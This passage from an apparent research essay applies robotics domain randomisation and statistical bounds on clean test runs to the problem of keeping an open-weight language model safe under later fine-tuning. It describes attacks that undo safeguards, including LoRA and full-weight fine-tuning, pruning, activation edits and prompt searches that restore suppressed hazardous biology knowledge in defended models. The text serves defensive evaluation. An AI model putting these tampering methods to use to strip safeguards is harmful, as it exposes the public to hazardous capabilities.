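| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Leaving out distractors quadrupled the error on cluttered tables, even though everything else still varied. Variation in one factor didn't make up for the absence of another. TAR failed similarly. It withstood new hazardous text but not LoRA, which its simulated attacks never used. Variety within a factor mattered too, as Tobin and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly with fewer than 1,000 textures.

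### Widening the ranges automatically

Somebody has to choose the ranges, and choosing them by hand takes many rounds of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice at OpenAI. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, gives each of d simulator parameters, such as friction or the size of the cube, a range from φᴸ to φᴴ. The controller trains in environments drawn uniformly from these ranges while a second process adjusts them:

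1. Each range starts as a single point, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The program picks one parameter, fixes it at the upper or lower edge of its range and draws all the others at random.
3. It runs the controller in that environment and records how many goals the controller reaches.
4. When it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the edge moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, the edge moves inwards.

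A range therefore grows only as fast as the controller learns to handle its extremes. Akkaya and colleagues measured the overall width by the entropy

H = (1/d) Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

so a rise of 0.69 means that the ranges have doubled in width on (geometric) average.

They first tested the method by having a robot hand turn a block to a series of target positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table converts the entropies into widths relative to ranges that the team had chosen manually for an earlier project. The results from the real hand are averages of ten trials.

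| Ranges | Relative width | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 1.0 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the hand-chosen and the large automatic ranges, because those two controllers trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did five times as well on the robot. The simulated tests used the hand-chosen ranges, so they hid the difference. In the other rows, controllers with wider ranges also trained for longer, so the results cannot show how much of the gain came from width alone.

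The Rubik's Cube results have the same complication. A full scramble needed 43 successful turns and flips. After two weeks of training, the controller with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 successes and the one with automatic ranges averaged 3.8. Neither completed half a scramble. The best controller, which had trained for months on a larger scale, averaged 26.8. It completed half the scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors. When cameras had to track the faces as well, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial completed the full scramble.

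Starting with narrow ranges and widening them also saved time. Akkaya and colleagues trained new controllers from scratch on fixed ranges taken from different stages of the automatic process. Training took longer when the fixed ranges were wider, and all of these controllers improved more slowly than one whose ranges widened during training.

The controller had a memory, which let it adjust to the environment it was in. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. Flips slowed again when the researchers wiped the memory partway through. A separate network, given the memory's contents, could predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Randomisation had therefore taught the controller to work out the physics as it went along, as well as to tolerate variation.

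### Finding informative environments

Uniform sampling gives as much training time to settings the controller has mastered as to those it finds hard. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can hurt performance, using a moon-landing game in which the main engine's strength varied from 8 to 20. The standard strength is 13, and weaker engines make landing harder. A controller trained on the whole range failed with weak engines, while one trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the range.

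Usually nobody knows in advance which settings are hard. In active domain randomisation, a sampler proposes settings, and the controller runs in both the proposed environment and the standard one. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to identify the environment from the controller's movements. The sampler gets more reward when the discriminator can tell the two apart, on the assumption that a struggling controller behaves unusually. In the moon-landing game, the sampler first concentrated on strong engines, then moved to weak ones once the controller had learned to handle the strong ones. The resulting controller performed almost as well as one trained on the hand-picked range. On two real robot arms, active sampling did at least as well as uniform sampling and gave more consistent results.

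The method can go wrong when some settings are impossible. Mehta and colleagues first let the engine strength go down to 6, although landing is almost impossible below about 8. The sampler concentrated on those cases, and the resulting controllers were useless. The researchers noticed the lopsided sampling and narrowed the range by hand.

### Regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid impossible environments by using regret, the difference between the best result anyone could have achieved and the result the controller did achieve. If U(π, e) is the reward of controller π in environment e, then

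regret(π, e) = max U(π′, e) − U(π, e)

where the maximum is over all controllers π′. In an impossible environment the best possible reward is as low as the controller's own, so the regret is zero. It is also close to zero in an environment the controller has mastered. Only environments that are solvable but not yet solved have high regret.

Suppose a controller scores 0 in a sealed maze, where the best possible score is 0, 0.1 in a difficult maze, where the best is 0.8, and 0.9 in an easy maze, where the best is 0.9. A program that searches for the lowest score picks the sealed maze, where the controller can learn nothing, while one that searches for the highest regret picks the difficult maze, where the regret is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

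The best possible score in a new environment is unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second controller. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together, one that designs environments and two controllers that try to solve them. The designer and the second controller each receive a reward equal to the second controller's score minus the first's, and the first controller receives the negative of that reward.

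They also prove that minimising the worst regret always selects a controller that succeeds in every solvable environment, provided two conditions hold. Some controller must be able to do this, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards among successes and the spread among failures. The regret of a controller that succeeds in every solvable environment never exceeds the larger of the two spreads. A controller that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimise the worst regret.

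In the experiments, controllers learned to find a goal among obstacles and then attempted new, hand-designed mazes. PAIRED's controllers solved one maze in 40% of trials and a harder one in 18%. Controllers trained against a designer that tried to minimise their score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained on randomly placed obstacles solved neither. Random placement rarely produces corridors, so uniform sampling can miss important structures even when its range includes them.

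A weak second controller makes the regret estimate less accurate. If neither controller can solve a solvable maze, the maze's estimated regret is zero and the designer is not rewarded for proposing it. Training several networks against one another may also fail to converge, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

### How many environments are enough

Computer games give the clearest counts, because a program can generate any number of levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a game where a character must reach a coin without hitting an obstacle. They trained agents on fixed sets of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of new levels the agents solved, with separate results for a game of random mazes.

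| Training levels | CoinRun, shallow network | CoinRun, deeper network | Mazes, deeper network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 | – |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 84.8 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 95.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 97.8 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 97.7 |
| No limit | 90.0 | 98.3 | 99.4 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved over 99% of the levels they had trained on but only two-thirds of new ones. The deeper network did better on CoinRun with 4,000 training levels than the shallow one did with unlimited levels. Mazes took many times more training levels than CoinRun to reach a similar score.

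*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do equally well on training levels and new ones. In another experiment, the agents played levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

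These figures don't translate directly into a number of fine-tuning runs. The game agents were trained from scratch, whereas a language model already has much knowledge and some safety training. A good start can reduce the variety needed. Tobin and colleagues got fairly accurate results from 5,000 simulated images with a network already trained on real photographs, and needed many more with one that wasn't. On the other hand, the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, and a developer has no generator for the fine-tuning runs that customers and attackers will do. TAR drew its 750 simulated attacks on biology from only six proxies, which is very few by the standard of these games.

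### When randomisation should transfer

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which randomisation is guaranteed to succeed. Their simulator can produce M environments, one of which behaves exactly like reality, but nobody knows which. Training finds the controller with the highest average reward across all M. The sim-to-real gap is how much less reward this controller gets in reality than the best possible controller would.

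Suppose some controller has a gap of at most C in each of the M environments. The trained controller has the best average reward, so its average gap is also at most C, and its gaps add up to at most MC. No gap is negative, so the gap in any one environment, including the real one, is at most MC.

When parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing reality exactly is zero, and the bound becomes

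gap ≤ C / ν + Lε

where ν is the probability of drawing an environment within a distance ε of reality, and L limits how fast the controller's reward can change with that distance. A range can contain reality and still give a poor guarantee if draws rarely land near it. Take ten independent parameters and double every range. If the neighbourhood of reality stays the same, ν falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the first term grows by as much.

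A controller with a memory can keep C small, because it can spend some time finding out which environment it is in and then act accordingly. With H steps in a trial, Chen and colleagues bound the gap by a constant times

D √(M³ H log(MH))

where D limits the average time a controller needs to get from any state to any other. The gap grows much more slowly than H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the trial gets longer. Without a memory, a controller can keep losing reward at every step. The same can happen with a memory if D has no limit, or if a large set of environments doesn't vary smoothly around reality.

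Akkaya and colleagues' robot improved as the ranges widened, a better result than this bound would suggest. Their results don't contradict the bound, because it describes the worst case and their controllers also trained for longer. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known bounds of this kind also require a finite set of actions, while most robots can vary their movements continuously.

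Randomisation can fail if none of the simulated environments matches reality. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality but none matches it. The most rewarding action slightly exceeds a safety limit in reality but stays within it in every simulator, so randomisation always picks that action, however the simulators are weighted. Sampling more simulators doesn't help, because they all share the same error. Similarly, if all of a developer's simulated attacks are slightly weaker than real ones, running more of them won't reveal the problem.

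### The cost of wide ranges

Wide randomisation ranges can make a controller cautious even in ordinary conditions. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that more randomisation made a racing controller more robust but limited its performance.

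*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real system first where precision matters, then randomising only around what remains uncertain. This advice is about how widely to vary each factor, not how many factors to vary. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, a 2026 study of robot arms, randomising five factors together gave the best results on real robots. Camera position and table height helped most, while background and lighting helped only modestly on their own. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to vary several important settings moderately than to vary one of them to extremes.

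### Where fine-tuning differs from physics

Some fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and share of harmful examples, can be varied along a scale like physical parameters. A developer could start with typical values and widen each range whenever the model stays safe at its edges. TAR's simulated biology attacks barely varied the learning rate, which left the model vulnerable to attacks with a much lower one. Testing the lower edge of the range might have exposed that weakness, provided the simulated run was long enough for small updates to undo the safeguards.

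Four ranges have eight edges, so testing each edge with three seeds takes 24 runs before any range has moved more than once. That is four times as many as the developer with six runs has. Runs of 64 steps would fit, because 24 of them take 1,536 steps and the budget allows 6,000, but short runs can miss damage that appears later. Akkaya and colleagues could search this way because simulated experience is easy to produce in large amounts, and their cube controller accumulated about 13,000 years of it.

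Datasets and training objectives are categories, so a developer can't add a missing one by widening a range. No mixture of Alpaca and school mathematics includes medical dialogues, and no halfway point between supervised learning and reinforcement learning would prepare a model for both. Somebody has to think of each missing category, as Tobin and colleagues had to think of distractors.

A robot's controller can also identify its environment and adapt its behaviour, whereas a developer releases one set of weights that must withstand every kind of later training. Each run changes the weights, but the model has no separate memory in which to identify the run and choose a defence. This removes the mechanism that makes C small in Chen and colleagues' theory, so their guarantee doesn't carry over even where the settings are numerical.

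The largest difference from robotics is that an attacker looks for the training run that breaks a model, whereas nobody sets the friction to make a robot drop its cube. In Chen and colleagues' argument, a controller whose gap averages C across M environments has an expected gap of C if the environment is drawn at random, but an opponent who chooses the environment can make the gap as large as MC. Random draws from realistic ranges therefore suit a developer worried about ordinary customers much better than one worried about attackers.

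Regret is easier to carry over. An attacker with enough data and computing can break any open-weight model, so a search for the most damaging run would tend to find runs that no defence could survive. To estimate regret, a developer could put a second model, with a different defence, through the same run p:

regret(p) ≈ s(p(θ₂)) − s(p(θ))

Here θ is the model in training and θ₂ is the second model. A run that breaks both scores zero, and a run that breaks only θ shows that better protection is possible. The two models should have similar general ability, because a model that writes gibberish can score well on safety. But regret is useful only for choosing training proxies. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about runs that break it, even if they would break every other model too.

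### Varied settings and noisy weights

Language-model researchers have begun to vary fine-tuning settings systematically, at least when testing. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved versions) made from two base models and two datasets. Every setting it tested affected the safety measurements, often substantially, and the effects depended on the dataset, the base model and the number of passes through the data. A developer who varies one setting and fixes the others may therefore draw a conclusion that holds only for those fixed values.

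Adding random noise to the weights is a cheaper form of randomisation, because it needs no simulated training at all. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) finds that ordinary safety training can leave a model vulnerable to such noise, and also to noise in its activations and to quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Its remedy is a second stage of safety training that uses zeroth-order optimisation. This technique estimates the gradient by moving the weights slightly in random directions and measuring how the loss changes. In effect, it lowers the average loss over many slightly altered models,

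E[L(θ + μu)]

where u is a random direction and μ the size of the change. That is domain randomisation with weight noise in place of a simulator. The second stage improved robustness, and the researchers applied it only to the layers that mattered most for robustness.

Weight noise is a weak proxy for fine-tuning, though, if Springer and colleagues are right that random changes mostly miss the few directions that matter for safety. Suppose 1,000 directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights. On average, a random change puts only one part in eight million of its squared length into those directions. A model that withstands a lot of noise may still lose its refusals after a short fine-tuning run on harmful examples.

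## What a given number of clean test runs proves

Domain randomisation draws training conditions at random, and a developer can draw test conditions the same way. If a program draws six held-out proxies independently from a stated distribution and the model fails on none of them, the developer can calculate a limit on how often the model is likely to fail under other runs from that distribution. A developer who picks the six by judgement learns only about those six and can't turn the result into a probability.

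### The basic bound

Let q be the distribution. A program that draws from q might choose a dataset, a training objective, a learning rate and a number of steps, each with fixed probabilities. A run fails if the safety score s(p(θ)) falls below a limit that the developer set beforehand. Let r be the probability that a run drawn from q fails. A single run is clean with probability 1 − r, and because the draws are independent, all n runs are clean with probability

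(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is above ε, this probability is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The developer chooses δ, the acceptable risk that a bad model passes by luck, and runs enough tests to make

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

If (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, then n clean runs rule out failure rates above ε at confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Six clean runs then rule out only failure rates above about 39%, because 0.607⁶ is about 0.05. Ruling out rates above 1% takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1 runs, which rounds up to 299.

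| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out, 95% confidence | Same, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 90% |
| 6 | 39% | 54% |
| 26 | 11% | 16% |
| 59 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

Beyond about 20 runs, the 95% limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs. Qi and colleagues' estimate for a 1,000-step run implies that 299 runs on a model with 8 billion weights would take about 2.6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. That is fifty times the computation available to the developer with six runs, but well within a large laboratory's capacity.

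Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for a popular open-weight model. If people fine-tune it 1,000 times, about ten of the resulting models will be unsafe.

The confidence level is the chance that the test rejects a bad model, not the chance that a model which passed is good. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, of which 990 fail in 40% of runs and ten never fail. About 46 of the bad models will get through six runs without failing (990 × 0.6⁶), along with all ten good ones. More than four in five of the models that pass are therefore bad, even though the test rejected over 95% of the bad ones.

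The calculation so far treats each run's safety score as exact, but a developer estimates it from a limited number of questions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, allow for this. In their framework a proxy is any requirement on an AI system, with its own test examples and pass mark, but their theorem also fits simulated fine-tuning. Suppose each run's score is an average over k questions, each scored from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Count a run as a failure only if its true average exceeds the pass mark by more than a margin γ. If more than a fraction ε of runs fail in this sense, all n appear clean with probability at most

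[1 − ε(1 − exp(−2kγ²))]ⁿ

StrongREJECT has 313 questions. With that many questions and a margin of 0.1, the correction is negligible. With a margin of 0.05, the inner bracket is about 0.79, and six clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 50%. These figures are only a rough guide for StrongREJECT itself, because the theorem assumes fresh questions for every run, and reusing one fixed set can make the same error recur in every run.

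Ruling out a high failure rate takes fewer runs than measuring the rate accurately. At 95% confidence, 29 clean runs rule out failure rates above 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 runs are enough to estimate an unknown rate to within ten percentage points at the same confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the number of proxies needed to estimate a rate to within ε must, in general, grow with 1/ε², whereas the number of clean runs needed to rule out rates above ε grows only with 1/ε.

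### When real training differs from the simulations

All of these limits apply to runs drawn from q. The developer cares about D, the distribution of later training that people will actually do. Let r_D be the failure rate under D, and let M be the largest value of D(p)/q(p), the ratio between a run's real and simulated probabilities. Adding up over the runs that fail,

r_D = Σ D(p) = Σ q(p) · D(p)/q(p) ≤ M · Σ q(p) = M · r

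If clean runs have limited r to ε, the real failure rate is at most Mε.

A second bound uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and q give to the same set of runs:

TV = ½ Σ |D(p) − q(p)|

Here the sum covers all runs, whether or not they fail. TV is the most that the probability of any set of runs can differ between D and q, so the probability of failure is at most TV higher under D than under q. If the failure rate under q is at most ε, the real failure rate is therefore at most ε + TV.

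For example, a developer might simulate three kinds of harmless fine-tuning in the wrong proportions, but with runs that match the real ones within each kind.

| Kind of data | Simulated share | Real share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Code and mathematics | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Innocent questions the model tends to refuse | 5% | 20% | 4 |

M is 4, and TV is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2. After 299 clean runs, ε is 1%, so the first bound, Mε, is 4% and the second, ε + TV, is 21%. After 26 clean runs, ε is about 11%, so the first bound is 44% and the second is 31%. The developer can use whichever bound is lower.

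The first bound can't be improved without knowing more about the failures. If runs on questions the model tends to refuse make up 5% of simulated runs and 20% of real ones, and a fifth of them fail while no other runs do, the simulated failure rate is 5% × 0.2 = 1% and the real one is 20% × 0.2 = 4%.

Neither bound helps with training that the program never simulates. Suppose a tenth of real runs use LoRA and q contains only full-weight training. For a LoRA run q(p) is zero, so M is infinite. TV is at least 0.1, so the second bound stays above 10% however many clean runs the developer collects. Such high limits are warranted, because the model could withstand every full-weight run and fail every LoRA run, as TAR's biology model nearly did. If all real training falls outside the simulated range, TV is 1 and the second bound gives no information.

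Conformal prediction, another statistical method, has the same problem. It uses the errors on past cases to calculate a range that should contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that correcting for large shifts can make this range infinite.

Sometimes a guarantee weakens gradually outside the tested range. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrated a rule for when a robot should decline to act, aiming to keep violations at or below 5%. The median violation rate was between 2.7% and 4.4% in four conditions within the calibrated range. As a parameter called σ increased beyond that range, the median rose to 5.4% at 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating on a slightly wider range than the expected one. A developer could do the same with learning rates and run lengths,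 but shouldn't count on the guarantee weakening gradually, given the jump that Guo and colleagues found between 100 and 5,000 LoRA examples.

A developer who knows the kinds of later training but not their proportions can test each kind separately. If the overall failure rate is above 5%, at least one kind must have a rate above 5%, and 59 runs of that kind would all be clean less than 5% of the time. With three kinds, 59 clean runs of each, or 177 in total, therefore give a 5% limit for any mixture of them. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives limits for a similar problem in engineering, where protection systems, such as those that shut down a plant in an emergency, meet different proportions of demands in use than in testing.

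Simulating the right kinds of fine-tuning dataset in the wrong proportions is easier to correct than simulating datasets that behave differently from real ones. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines classifiers that answer only when they are likely to be right. In one test, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose from 6.25% to 30%, and the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix restored this to 93.5%, although the system then answered fewer than half the requests. Reweighting couldn't help when the requests stayed the same but the correct outcomes changed. With a 10% change of that kind, recalibration made the system decline every request. The comparable danger in fine-tuning is that a real dataset of a familiar kind does more damage than the simulated datasets of that kind.

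### Testing a method across simulated worlds

The clean-run bound can also apply to the procedure that produces a model. Kalai (2025) proposed this in a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. He defines an alignment process as the code that trains and aligns a model, as distinct from the resulting weights. An evaluator would run this code in many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated people, and a program would decide whether each outcome counted as a failure. Failures could include unfairness, loss of control over the AI, or a malicious user causing a catastrophe.

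If the worlds are independent draws from a distribution and the process succeeds in all of them, it will probably succeed in another world from the same distribution. With 26 worlds, the upper limit on the failure rate is again about 11%. A simulation also lets the evaluator follow a disaster to its end, which would be unsafe in reality.

Kalai cautions that the real world is what matters, and that the evaluator has to construct a distribution from which the real world is a plausible draw. He argues that a broad range of simulations is still better than a single imitation of reality, because a single imitation gives no guarantee if it is wrong. He compares this to testing whether something works for him by trying it on many other people, or even on animals. He also warns that the simulators could be too strict or too simple, and that the method needs to become much more efficient.

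Kalai said the idea was loosely based on a 2021 paper from his time at Microsoft Research, but he didn't name the paper. Judging by the date and subject, he probably meant *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2021). *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* studies how a learner can cope with new domains, such as road signs in a US state it has never seen. In the paper's model, states are drawn from a distribution, and the learner receives a separate dataset from each of several states. It can then have a guarantee for new states drawn from the same distribution. Garg and colleagues call generalisation to arbitrary domains "clearly impossible", since an algorithm can't be expected to recognise a yield sign if it has never seen anything like one.

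Another test of the idea used web pages from several universities. The algorithm dropped features that predicted a page's category well at one university but not at another, and this improved its predictions for universities outside the training data.

For durable safety, Kalai's proposal would mean testing a defence such as TAR as a method. Each draw would include a starting model, a set of safety data and a later training run, and the developer would apply the defence from scratch before attacking the resulting model. Unlike a clean record for one set of weights, a clean record across these draws would also be evidence about the next model, provided that model was a plausible draw. Every draw would require a full round of safety training as well as a test, and for TAR that training includes 48,000 simulated steps.

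*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) makes a related proposal to estimate the risk of an AI system's behavior from repeated simulations, using a scenario generator that the evaluator declares in advance. In a December 2025 tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues, in *Human-AI Alignment*, Kalai lists simulation among the tools for evaluating future systems and describes the area as wide open.

### When the sampled runs shape the design

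The calculations so far assume that the model was fixed before the test. A developer who adjusts the model until it passes every sampled run needs a different calculation, because the model has been fitted to those particular runs. For certain optimisation problems, engineers have such a calculation, called the scenario approach.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, consider a design with d adjustable numbers. The engineer draws N cases at random and picks the cheapest design that satisfies all of them. The violation probability V is the chance that a new case breaks this design. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and has a unique best design, then

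P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The sum runs from i = 0 to d − 1, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from N. With one adjustable number (d = 1), only the first term remains, and the formula becomes the clean-run bound, (1 − ε)ᴺ.

This is because at most d of the cases determine the best design, and removing any other case leaves it unchanged. If the engineer knew in advance which d cases these would be, the remaining N − d would act as an independent test, and they would all be clean with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ whenever V exceeded ε. Nobody knows this in advance, so an earlier and cruder bound multiplied that probability by C(N, d), the number of ways to choose d cases from N. Campi and Garatti's formula is the best possible because it is exact for some problems.

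One illustration of the formula uses 1,650 random points on a plane and the straight strip with the smallest vertical width that contains them all. The strip has three adjustable numbers: its slope, height and width. The formula shows, with about 99.999% confidence, that the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution that produced the points. The older bound gave no guarantee for this example. Designs with more adjustable numbers need more test cases. At the same confidence, limiting the failure rate to 5% takes 225 cases for a design fixed in advance and 581 for one with ten adjustable numbers.

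A fine-tuning service could use the formula to set a limit on training length. Suppose it trains with a constant learning rate and wants to allow as many steps as it safely can. It draws 59 customer-like runs at random, records the step at which each first becomes unsafe, and sets the limit just before the earliest of these steps. Because the limit is the only number being set, 59 runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of new runs from the same distribution would become unsafe within it. If the service had two numbers to set and the problem stayed convex, it would need 93 runs for the same guarantee.

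The formula gives no useful guarantee for a language model trained against a few proxies, because d, the number of adjustable numbers in the model, is in the billions, and the sum equals one whenever d is larger than N. The formula also assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network isn't one. *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) extends the theory to learning algorithms and replaces d with k, the number of training examples the result depends on. For large N, the paper's upper bound on the probability that a new example would change the result approaches k/N. In suitable learning problems, this also limits the probability of error.

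The extension applies without convexity, but only if dropping the unneeded examples leaves the result unchanged. This rarely holds in ordinary neural-network training, because every example changes the weights a little. If a model depends on all six of its training proxies, k/N is 6/6 and the theory offers no guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many training proxies a learner needs before success on them implies success on others. For now, a developer has to get statistical evidence from separate held-out runs.

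### Runs that should not count

A developer could save 13 checkpoints from each of two runs, find all 26 safe and claim a limit of 11% on the failure rate. But checkpoints from the same run share the data, the settings and most of the weight changes. If they always pass or fail together, the developer has only two independent results and a limit of 78%. Similarly, if the dataset alone decides whether the model fails, 26 separate runs on two datasets give only two independent results, however much the learning rates and seeds vary. Garg and colleagues use just the first example from each dataset in one of their proofs, because only those examples are independent draws.

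Checkpoints are still useful for finding failures, since one unsafe checkpoint is enough to fail a run. A developer who isn't sure how independent the runs are can build that doubt into the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022) do this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, where they derive cautious limits for software that has passed every test.

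**Runs that influenced the model.** The derivation requires the developer to fix the model before drawing the test runs, so training proxies and tests that prompted a design change don't count. Choosing among finished models causes a milder version of the problem. If the developer tests ten versions on the same 26 runs and publishes one that passes, the chance that at least one bad version passes is at most 10(1 − ε)²⁶, which raises the limit from 11% to 18%. This calculation also fails if the developer repaired the model after seeing which runs broke it, because the developer did not fix the versions in advance.

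Testing each version on fresh runs doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer keeps trying versions until one passes. A model that fails in 40% of runs has a 4.7% chance of passing all six. If 20 successive versions all fail at that rate, the chance that at least one passes its six runs is 62%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer could divide it equally among the 20 attempts, allowing 0.25% each. Each version would then need 12 clean runs, not six, to support the same 39% upper limit on its failure rate.

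A failure rate is an average over runs drawn from q, but an attacker needs only one run that works. If 1% of runs break a model, an attacker who draws 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. A developer needs the same number of clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, so an attacker with an equal budget will probably find weaknesses that the developer could only just detect. An attacker who searches deliberately can find them in fewer runs.

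Attackers can also study the released model before choosing how to train it, which makes D depend on θ. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the scenario approach to problems in which a decision changes the distribution of cases. Its guarantee for a given decision requires cases drawn from the distribution that the decision produces. A developer could obtain such cases for a new defence by asking skilled people to attack it, but their attempts would build on one another, so the count of failed attempts would not meet the formula's requirement of independent cases.

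## Choosing few test runs from many by how they overlap

Test runs drawn at random may duplicate each other. If two fine-tuning runs damage the same models, testing a new model on both reveals little more than testing it on one. To find such duplicates, the developer can try many runs on many models once, record which runs damage which models, and group the runs that damage the same ones. Later tests need only one run from each group. Because these runs are chosen to miss as few kinds of failure as possible, rather than at random, passing every test no longer puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

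Suppose a developer tries three fine-tuning runs on eight models. Run A breaks the safety property in models 1 to 5, run B in models 1 to 4 and run C in models 6 to 8. A and B each break it in more models than C does, but together they expose only five weak models, because B's four are all among A's five. A and C together expose all eight. A developer who can make only two runs on each new model should therefore keep A and C.

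*Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) saved computing time on image classifiers by measuring how closely the results of 11 attacks correlated and merging the similar attacks.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a table of this kind for language models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods, including RepNoise and TAR, to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight checkpoints from each method. They also included a TAR model that its developers had released, for a total of 65 models.

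They attacked every model in 11 ways and recorded how much each attack raised accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Two of these used gradients to search for an effective string, two searched without gradients, and one used a prompt written by a person. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two altered its internal activations, one pruned the least important 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning used LoRA on harmless general text. The other two used biology papers to restore the knowledge, one with LoRA and one by training all the weights. These two are called the harmful fine-tunings below, although some versions of them used only papers without hazardous content.

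The next table gives results for five of the eight methods, using the best checkpoint from each. RR, or representation rerouting, pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text away from their original directions. ELM trains the model to imitate one that lacks the hazardous knowledge. The first three numeric columns show percentage accuracy on hazardous biology.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
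|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score is the fall in hazardous accuracy minus the fall in general ability, divided by the largest possible fall in hazardous accuracy. A model that guesses at random on hazardous biology and has lost no other ability scores 1. TAR resisted tampering best but scored only 0.09, because the text its models wrote was often not fluent.

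Eleven numbers describe each model in the full table, one for each attack. Principal component analysis produces a shorter description. It finds the weighted sum of the 11 numbers that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If two attacks always rose and fell together, a single sum could capture both. Formally, the first component is the list of weights v, of length 1, that maximises

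Σᵢ uᵢ (xᵢ · v)²

where xᵢ holds the 11 results for model i, measured from each attack's average, and uᵢ is the model's unlearning score. Che and colleagues included uᵢ so that models with better unlearning would count for more.

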